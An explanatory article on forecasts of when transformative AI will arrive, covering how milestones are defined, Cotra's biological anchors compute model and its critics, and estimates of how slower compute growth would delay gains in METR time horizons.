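# Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive and how much they depend on growth in computing power

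## What a date for transformative AI refers to

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to the second half of the century. At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive during 2027. At the late end, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median AI expert named 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every desk-based occupation, with a one-in-four chance of a date after 2065. The two groups disagree about AI, but they are also dating different events, so the 23 years between 2027 and 2050 overstate or understate their disagreement by an amount that can't be determined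 from the two dates alone.

### The events behind the dates

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Its staff wanted to discuss very large effects of AI without first settling what the AI would be like inside. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) roughly defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It then gives a more detailed test that AI could pass in any of several ways. The AI could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the work that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs, or over half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons,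 could drive the transition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, would very likely pass. A system well short of AGI might also pass if, for example, it were extremely good at designing experiments but poor at most other things.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser found that most people who encounter this definition mistake it for the "fourth industrial revolution", a term that usually refers to a far smaller change. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the original industrial revolution than they did around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war.

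A forecast of transformative AI needs a definition that is easy to check. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model for Open Philanthropy produced the best-known date, 2050, told interviewer Daniel Filan that she counts AI as transformative if it makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from just under 3 percent to about 32 percent.

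Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, summarised Cotra's model for lay readers but applied it to a different event, the arrival of AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He calls such AI PASTA, and reported about a 50 percent chance of it by 2055. Automated science would presumably raise growth, but with some delay, because building factories takes time. Cotra and Karnofsky therefore use one model to date two events that may happen in different years.

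The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2027 forecasts, defines its milestones by what AI can do rather than by its economic effects. Its Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. A stronger milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. Lifland and colleagues give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher while the world economy kept growing at 3 percent. The forecasters expect much larger effects to follow soon, because automated researchers would build better AI, but someone could accept their forecast of when the milestone will be reached and still doubt that these effects will follow.

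In the survey, AGI means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The 2050 date is a forecast of the year in which more than half of the survey's panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after the system appears. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord instead forecasts the arrival of AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were wrong and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038.

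The choice of event matters most when the forecast is for the near future. Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that changing the definition can easily double or triple a forecast of a few years. She gave the example of automating AI research. AI reaches "adequacy" when it could keep research going without humans, however badly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow research more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when research would go faster without the people. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within one more year, so her forecast for automated AI research could be about two years or about five, depending on the definition.

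Loose wording has even led to a dispute about whether AGI has already arrived. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met that definition, and Cotra rejected the claim in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Forecasters also change their own criteria. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) put the chance of transformative AI by 2050 at 60 percent. Cotra's dates had moved earlier partly because she now required less of an AI for it to count as transformative.

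### From an affordable training run to a changed economy

Cotra defines transformative AI by economic growth, but her model calculates when someone could afford to train a suitable AI model, not when growth will speed up. During training, an AI model works through a vast number of examples and adjusts itself after each, which takes computation that someone has to pay for. Karnofsky describes the forecast date as the year when the falling cost of the necessary training run equals the rising amount a lab can spend.

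This date is a stand-in for the arrival of the technology, as Cotra told Filan. Transformative AI could come earlier if a collection of specialised systems, some of them partly programmed by hand, changed the world before any lab could pay for one general model. It could come later if labs had the money for the computation but lacked the data, or the practice environments in which a model learns by trying. Karnofsky suspects that this last problem, finding a way to let an AI make an enormous number of attempts at a task like doing science, may matter more than hiring researchers or running experiments.

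Most workplaces may take years to adopt a capable AI system after it exists. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander uses "diffusion gap" for the time between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives even odds that the gap will be less than ten years. He bases this on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, and he shortens the figure because AI has so far spread faster. In the scenario he thinks most likely, the capable system exists in 2031 and AI has taken over more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. He also expects AI that outperforms the greatest human experts to arrive before the earlier kind has finished spreading, so the AI that changes the economy may be much stronger than the one whose date he forecast.

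Open Philanthropy's dates fall somewhere in the middle of this sequence. Muehlhauser explained in a footnote that he and his colleagues did not necessarily expect the full impact within the forecast period, and meant only that it might be more or less locked in by then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several more end points that people mean when they talk about timelines, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

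### Median, most likely year and full distribution

Even for one well-defined event, a single year summarises a spread of probabilities. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the modal year is the one its forecasters think most likely, and the median is the date by which they see a 50 percent chance that the event has happened. The two differ in AI forecasts because the distributions are lopsided. The event cannot happen before the present but might take many decades, so the probability is concentrated in the near years, with a long tail after them.

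Forethought's essay gives the example of a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project held earlier in 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that such AI would exist by then. The other 73 percent was spread over decades, with no single later year as likely as 2028. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, but nearly all published forecasts have this shape. Ord thinks that a sensible policy maker who saw the whole curve would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when such AI would arrive, and that this would be a better summary than "four years".

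Confusing the two summaries has already led to inaccurate news reports. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes humans in 2027. That was the group's most likely year, and their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander acknowledged that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 while the group was writing, and that they kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would be annoying. Newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was the end of 2030, about two and a half years later than his old median. Measuring from 2027 instead overstates the delay by a year.

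The AI Futures Project also reports the date its model gives when every assumption is set to its median value. This date is neither a median forecast nor a most likely year, and it sometimes differs significantly from the median of many simulated runs with varying assumptions. Forecasters also attach conditions to their dates. The 2027 forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The survey's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely.

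### How growth in compute becomes a date

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, run or experiment with AI. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Here the abbreviation always refers to a count of operations, though engineers often use nearly the same one for operations per second. As the research group Epoch AI explains, Cotra treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress, which lets her replace a vague question with a measurable quantity.

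Training compute is the compute used to produce one model. Kokotajlo and colleagues put it at 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, from 2023. That is a 67-fold increase, or about 1.8 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Experiment compute is the compute researchers use to test ideas for better models, including the many that fail.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same ability with less compute. If a new method needs half as much, each chip is in effect worth two. Forecasters therefore keep track of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year:

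effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab spends $100 million on a training run at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Its training compute is 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods have become ten times as efficient since the base year, its effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP. If "spending" means the purchase price of the chips, training compute also depends on the length of the run, because a cluster does twice as much computation in six months as in three. If the lab rents its chips, the rental cost already reflects the length of the run.

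Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use compute that the formula does not include. The algorithmic gain therefore also depends partly on money and chips, and forecasters disagree about how strongly.

Because the factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add. If spending grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, FLOP per dollar by 0.1 and algorithmic efficiency by 0.2, effective compute grows by 0.5 a year. To get a date, a forecaster also needs a compute requirement, meaning the effective compute that they think transformative AI takes. The distance from today's largest training run to that requirement then gives the wait:

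years to wait = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

If the computing power required is a million times today's level, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude, and the level rises by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the wait is 12 years. Each further order of magnitude in the requirement adds two years. After 12 years the training run becomes affordable, but the economy will not yet have changed.

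People who forecast early dates also use effective compute. The AI Futures Project's model estimates how much is required for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead originally based this requirement on the time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they prefer to base it on how much AI already speeds up engineers at the leading companies.

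Dividing the gap by the yearly gain works only while the gain stays steady. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) considers a case where the gain changes, because AI improves enormously within months or years, mainly through software that uses the same compute more efficiently. A forecaster who expects this has to add up the gains year by year. If the gain were 0.5 orders of magnitude a year for four years and then doubled to 1, the same gap of 6 would close in eight years instead of 12.

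## The view that AI arrives when enough compute can be bought

Some forecasters think compute is the main thing missing for transformative AI. In their view, researchers already know one crude way to produce a very capable system, which is to build a neural network about as large as a brain and train it on a vast number of examples of difficult work. A neural network is a program with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. No lab can afford such a training run yet, so these forecasters expect transformative AI in the year when one first can, as the cost falls and labs' budgets grow.

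Epoch AI gives several reasons for taking this view seriously. Many of the designs behind modern AI were decades old, and they beat other approaches only once researchers had enough compute to run them. Training compute had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithms for recognising images had become 44 times as efficient since 2012. This comparison slightly favours compute, because the 44-fold figure comes from a single kind of task. Researchers have also found fairly regular "scaling laws" that relate a network's performance to its compute, data and parameters. Compute is also easy to measure, which helps forecasters but isn't evidence that it matters most.

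### Earlier dates based on computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match human intelligence between 2010 and 2020, when he expected a single supercomputer to have the processing power of a brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the growth of computing and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, relied on similar trends, and by 2011 his median estimate for human-level AI was 2028.

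The hardware Moravec predicted now exists. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander mentions a Japanese supercomputer capable of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a hundred times the middle estimate for a human brain, and asks why we don't have AI already. He answers that training a network takes far more compute than running it. GPT-3 runs on a machine perhaps ten times as powerful as an ordinary desktop, but training it on such a machine would have taken tens to hundreds of years. An estimate based only on the brain's speed omits the compute needed for training.

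### How Cotra estimated the compute requirement

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) accounts for the compute needed for training. She posted it as a draft, and her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked readers not to share the graphs widely because many of the numbers were still in flux. She first asks how much compute it would take to train a transformative model using only the methods of 2020. Because the brain is the only known example of general intelligence, she uses six biological anchors, which are quantities from biology that might indicate the answer.

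Three of the six start from the brain's processing power. A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires roughly once a second. At about one FLOP per firing, that comes to around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra raises the figure to 10¹⁶, because engineered things tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also compares AI systems with animals of similar processing power, and judges AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, to be about as impressive as a honeybee. Alexander reasonably asks what each is supposed to be impressive at.

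The networks of 2020 performed a fairly stable number of FLOP per parameter. From that ratio Cotra infers that a network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, a few thousand times as many as GPT-3. The compute needed to train it is then:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second, which for reading is three or four words. The number of examples grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, a rule Cotra took mostly from experiments on language models.

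Horizon length is the hardest of these terms to pin down. It is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. About a second is enough for guessing the next word of a text, but running a company might require ten years. Cotra's horizon length is an assumption about training, and a higher figure means a more expensive model. METR's time horizon is a separate measure that comes from testing finished models, where a higher figure indicates greater capability.

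Cotra estimates the compute needed to train an AI that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She guesses that it would need at least 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which puts it between a bee and a mouse. She sets the horizon at one hour of play, or 3,600 seconds per training example, and a network of that size needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ examples. Multiplying the seconds per example by the FLOP per second and the number of examples gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $200 million at 2020 prices. She wasn't surprised that nobody had spent that much on an AI that plays games.

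Cotra considers every horizon from one second to several years plausible for transformative AI. She argues for long horizons because such an AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and ordinary training is far less efficient. Professional StarCraft players practise for a few years, while DeepMind gave AlphaStar the equivalent of 400,000 years of play. Cotra doubts that researchers will soon write a learning procedure as good as a person's. They may instead have to train a network to learn well, in which case each training example would be a whole episode of learning something. Evolution selected animals for this ability over generations that lasted months or years, so she takes horizons of that length as the naive default.

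Developers can also shorten the horizon. A human supervisor can immediately reward an action whose benefits will come much later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. Developers may also be able to divide long reasoning into short steps that a network can learn separately. OpenAI's program for the game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about 20. It won mainly because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

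A toy calculation of Cotra's shows how much the compute requirement depends on horizon length. Suppose that some share of the training examples teaches one-second skills, the same share of the remainder teaches ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent. The compute requirement changes by the same factor, roughly 150,000, and Cotra had no measurements from which to judge which share was closer to the truth. According to Karnofsky, her technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious. She split the range into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year, and treated each as a separate anchor.

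### The other anchors and their weights

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. That is 10⁹ seconds at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times what training GPT-3 took. Cotra doesn't think that would be enough, because networks learn from far more experience than a person has and babies are born with abilities that evolution gave them. She puts the median at 10²⁷ FLOP. She was right to raise it, since training GPT-4 later took 20 times the raw lifetime figure and GPT-4 did not transform the economy.

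For the genome anchor, Cotra keeps the brain's processing power but assumes the network needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸, and uses horizons of a year or more. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into brains, and researchers might find a similar shortcut. Alexander objects that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours, and that most of a genome has nothing to do with intelligence. Cotra is also sceptical, because if the anchor were right, her video-game learner would have cost only a few million dollars and somebody would probably have built it.

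The evolution anchor is the total compute of every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm, using 10⁴ FLOP per second. She multiplies that by 10²¹ animals alive at any time and by 10¹⁶ seconds to get 10⁴¹ FLOP. She thinks researchers could improve on natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations, but she does not lower the figure because she may have undercounted elsewhere.

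Before combining the anchors, Cotra removed the amounts of compute that labs could already afford. If 10²³ FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, were enough for transformative AI, some company would presumably have made a fortune from it. She assigned no probability to amounts below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. This cut about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's distribution and about 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's, and moved the lifetime anchor's median to 10²⁸. The table gives her medians after this step.

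| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person's growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
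| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | No estimate | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She thought it 80 percent likely that the long-horizon amount of compute or less would be enough, though she could see how somebody might say one in three. She thought it 90 percent likely that the evolution amount or less would be enough, which left a 10 percent chance that every anchor is too low. She could imagine defending 25 percent for that case, but not 50. Her evidence is that, by her estimate, AlphaStar's entire training run used less compute than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do a good deal more than the first jellyfish. If the requirement exceeds all the anchors, she assumes that transformative AI won't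 arrive this century.

Each anchor has its own spread of possible FLOP figures. The combined distribution is the sum of these spreads, weighted by the probabilities in the last column. Its middle lies near the medium-horizon anchor, but it stretches over more than ten orders of magnitude, so a forecast built on it can't be precise, however carefully Cotra handled the steps that follow.

### How the requirement became a date

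At 2020 prices of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the compute for the medium-horizon requirement would have cost $300 quadrillion, a few thousand times the world's annual output. Cotra then projected how soon that much compute would become affordable.

For algorithms, her main evidence was the 44-fold gain in image recognition, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. She expected slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can't test their improvements directly on something nobody has built. She assumed that the compute requirement halves every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and she capped the total improvement this century, at a factor of a thousand for the medium-horizon anchor.

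She assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million, then level off. Prices had recently been halving only every three or four years. She expected some return to the older, faster pace, partly because of chips designed for AI, but considered this her least robust forecast.

For spending, she started from about $1 million for AlphaStar and projected a $1 billion training run by 2025. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the output of the world's largest economy. For comparison, the Manhattan Project took about half a percent of American output at its height. On these figures, spending reaches that cap in the early 2040s, and its growth then slows from about 41 percent a year to 3 percent, the rate at which she expects the economy to grow.

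A rough calculation with the medium-horizon anchor shows how this approach produces a mid-century date. By 2045, better algorithms would have reduced the requirement by the full factor of a thousand, to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. A dollar would buy about 10²⁰ FLOP, and 1 percent of American output would be around $440 billion, so the largest affordable training run would be about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, slightly more than the requirement.

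Cotra ran this comparison over the whole distribution. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, later compared her inputs with those of a forecasting tournament. It reports that Cotra's best-guess model gives an 8 percent chance that the compute is affordable by 2030, about 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The model reaches 50 percent in 2052. Cotra chose 2050 as her own median, a round number that doesn't suggest too much precision.

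The 46 percent refers only to affordable compute, so she also had to judge how much earlier or later transformative AI itself might arrive. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the next few years, when a lack of data or testing could hold labs back, and too low for the long run, because by the 2070s somebody would probably have found a completely different route. She assumed the two errors would roughly cancel, which is a reasonable guess but not something she calculated.

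### The 2022 revision

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. She now put the chance of transformative AI at 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. In 2020 she had put the chance by 2036 at 15 percent.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. She had pictured an AI that could automate science in general, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could build the rest. If people would need ten years to get from that point to an AI that could automate science, automated researchers who made the field ten times faster would need one year.

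The lower bar also weakened her case for long horizons. Plenty of code is available for training, and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code. A model could therefore become good at AI development through short-horizon training, without learning new skills as efficiently as a person. Cotra gave significant weight to a new anchor, in which labs simply scale up language models to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of one second instead of 32.

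Some of her inputs were also wrong. A dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much compute as she had assumed, because of newer chips, discounts for large companies and better use of each chip. She had also treated research progress as a fixed trend, but profitable AI would probably attract more investment and take over some of the research. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy later modeled this feedback.

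One finding moved Cotra's forecast later instead of earlier. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the number of training examples should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, faster than Cotra had assumed. She had based the size of her network on the brain, so more data per parameter meant that training it would take more compute. Some readers thought this was backwards, because Chinchilla had shown labs how to get a better model out of the same compute, which should bring transformative AI closer. They had a point, since more data per parameter implies a later date only if the network has to be as large as a brain.

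The revised probabilities also rise unevenly, by almost 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1 point a year in the following decade. Cotra argued that the rise slows because labs can multiply their spending quickly only while it is small. If the boom hasn't produced transformative AI by the 2040s, a single training run will already cost tens of billions of dollars and further growth will be slow. On this compute view, the chance of success in a given year depends on how fast the inputs are growing.

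### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), though he expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He thought the compute used by brains or evolution is uninformative about how much an engineered system will need, because the engineered system will use its compute differently. Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build spaceships. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that spaceships will arrive once shipyards can build something as big as the moon.

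Yudkowsky also thought that new methods would make any estimate based on current ones obsolete. In a passage Alexander quotes, he challenged the model's defenders to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, but only the technology of 2006. If efficiency had simply doubled three or four times in that decade, this would be possible. It almost certainly isn't, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers. A smooth trend in efficiency gives the wrong answer when an old method can't do a task with any amount of compute that people could afford.

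Karnofsky replies in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the argument did not depend on labs using the methods of 2020. Cotra had estimated when one very wasteful route would become affordable. If somebody finds a cheaper route first, transformative AI comes earlier, and the estimate still holds as a "soft upper bound" on the date. On this reading, the Go challenge does little to weaken the estimate. It shows that new methods can bring sudden large gains, but such gains would move the date earlier, which the bound already allows.

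An upper bound requires that the wasteful route would eventually work, and Yudkowsky denied this too. He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving early and behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". Karnofsky thought that a design not far from GPT-3's would probably work, given decades for further innovation. Events have favoured Karnofsky's view. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander credits Cotra with being right about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger networks with more compute keep becoming more capable. He also finds that her assumptions held up in most places where critics had challenged them. Yudkowsky's literal claim remains untested, because labs combined scale with other training methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

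Yet Alexander also concludes that a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra had assumed. Yudkowsky was right that better methods would make her estimates outdated, but less right about how this would happen. Karnofsky had doubted that a new paradigm would displace deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) by 2040, and the gains so far have come largely from improvements within deep learning.

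Yudkowsky also distrusted Cotra's date because her median was exactly 30 years away. That fit "Platt's law", the half-joking rule, named after the writer Charles Platt, that AI forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't follow the rule closely, and that people who had read Cotra's work held medians from under 15 years to 40. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020, arguing that if transformative AI arrives around the middle of the century, the forecast was impressively close for a time when most people thought the whole idea could be ignored. That is fair, but one near miss is weak evidence for a method, and Moravec had left out training. He underestimated the compute needed and was too confident that compute was sufficient, and both errors made his date too early.

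One reader of Cotra's announcement defended the framework more boldly than Karnofsky did, arguing that it assumes almost nothing. Someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can enter a much higher compute requirement and let it fall at the rate that data collection improves. That makes the model useful for locating disagreements. But the more views it can accommodate, the less the biology contributes to the answer, which then depends mostly on the weights and trends each forecaster chooses.

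Karnofsky regarded the date from Cotra's model as a soft upper bound, meaning a date by which transformative AI will probably have arrived. A median forecast should normally be earlier than that, but his own at the time was about 2060, later than the model's date. He explained that he adjusts towards later dates because an extraordinary claim carries a burden of proof, but he doesn't fully address the conflict. Cotra agreed that cheaper routes to transformative AI would tend to make her estimates too late, but still used 2050 as a central estimate because other obstacles could make them too early.

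## The view that slower growth in compute would delay AI by years

Cotra's model produces a date only because affordable compute keeps growing until it reaches the amount transformative AI requires. Some forecasters conclude that AI has improved quickly because companies multiplied their compute year after year, and that it will improve more slowly once limits on power, chips or money keep them from continuing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how far METR's time horizon would fall behind its trend if OpenAI's compute grew only as fast as the company projects. In that scenario, some milestones would come seven years later than the trend implies.

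### From slower compute to slower progress

From 2019 to 2025, the length of the software tasks that the best models could complete half the time doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's research compute also grew at a fairly constant rate. Whitfill and colleagues define research compute as compute used for training and experiments, excluding compute used to serve customers. They estimated it from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, converting dollars into FLOP with some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them.

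Their first assumption is that time horizon depends only on effective compute:

time horizon = F(training compute × algorithmic gain)

F can be almost any smooth function. The second assumption is about where the algorithmic gain comes from. They borrow a standard economic model of research, in which ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and treat experiment compute as the only input. If a lab ran the same amount of experiments every year, its algorithms would improve by a smaller and smaller percentage. To keep the percentage steady, the lab has to keep increasing its experiment compute. After an adjustment that takes some months, the two growth rates settle into a fixed ratio:

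growth rate of algorithmic gain = r × growth rate of experiment compute

Whitfill and Anson Ho earlier estimated r at about 0.95 for OpenAI, so algorithms improve nearly as fast as experiment compute grows. A slowdown in compute therefore slows the growth of both training runs and the experiments that make them more efficient. If training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, the two parts of effective compute, slow down in the same proportion.

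It remains to get from effective compute to time horizon. Since both trends were steady, a given percentage increase in effective compute must have lengthened the time horizon by about the same percentage each time. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that doubling effective compute makes the time horizon about 37 percent longer. The forecast itself doesn't need that number, because the historical ratio is enough:

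future time-horizon growth = future compute growth × (past time-horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, and a doubling that used to take seven months takes 14.

The proportional growth is weak evidence of causation, because any two quantities that grew steadily over the same years will look proportional. OpenAI's staff also grew, by about 60 percent a year. There was no slowdown in compute from 2019 to 2025 that would show how the time horizon responds when only compute growth changes. The causal claim therefore depends mostly on the assumption that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress.

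### The check on Llama and Qwen

Researchers can check part of the theory without waiting for a slowdown. If a developer trains several models with the same methods but different amounts of compute, the models' time horizons should form a straight line when plotted against compute, with both on logarithmic scales, and the slope should be the same for different developers. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from its scores on other benchmarks, and ran Llama on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

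Across 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single shared slope accounted for about 91 percent of the remaining variation (an R-squared of 0.906). The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949.

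That is a good fit over about four orders of magnitude, but it comes from only two families, and some of the flattening remains. Whitfill and colleagues don't treat it as decisive. The check also can't test the more contested half of the theory, that better algorithms depend on experiment compute, because it holds the algorithms fixed and varies the training compute.

The same slope implies algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly twofold to 37-fold, so the central figure's agreement with an earlier estimate is only weak evidence that it is correct.

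### How long the delays would be

Whitfill and colleagues based their estimates of future compute on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, reported by the news site The Information. These imply growth close to the historical rate until about 2028 and slower growth after that. The researchers assumed that the 2029–30 rate continues after 2030, and that FLOP per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. AI would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2029 if the old trend in time horizon continued, but not until 2033 with the projected compute. An 80 percent success rate on these tasks would come seven years later than on the trend.

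A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after it begins. If the doubling time rises from seven months to 14 on some date, a milestone that was one doubling away arrives seven months late, and one that was six doublings away arrives three and a half years late. Models always manage shorter tasks at 80 percent success than at 50 percent, so the 80 percent milestone for a given task length is further away.

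The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data would lengthen the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed slightly diminishing returns to compute, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. If returns rise instead, their main results overstate the delay. Lifland and colleagues report that people disagree strongly about whether time horizon should grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and that the answer can change a forecast greatly. They also doubt that any particular time horizon corresponds to an AI that could replace a company's programmers, so a seven-year delay in one-month software tasks doesn't necessarily mean a seven-year delay in transformative AI.

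Measurements in 2026 have cast doubt on the 2033 date. From 2024 the time horizon doubled about every four months instead of every seven. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from the previous record of about five hours, set by a model released two and a half months earlier. Partly because of such results, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

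A working month is about 167 hours, a little under four doublings from 12 hours. Models would reach that length around the middle of 2028 at seven months per doubling, and around the middle of 2027 at four months. OpenAI's projected slowdown begins only in about 2028, so the 50 percent milestone would be delayed little or not at all. The starting point is very uncertain. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

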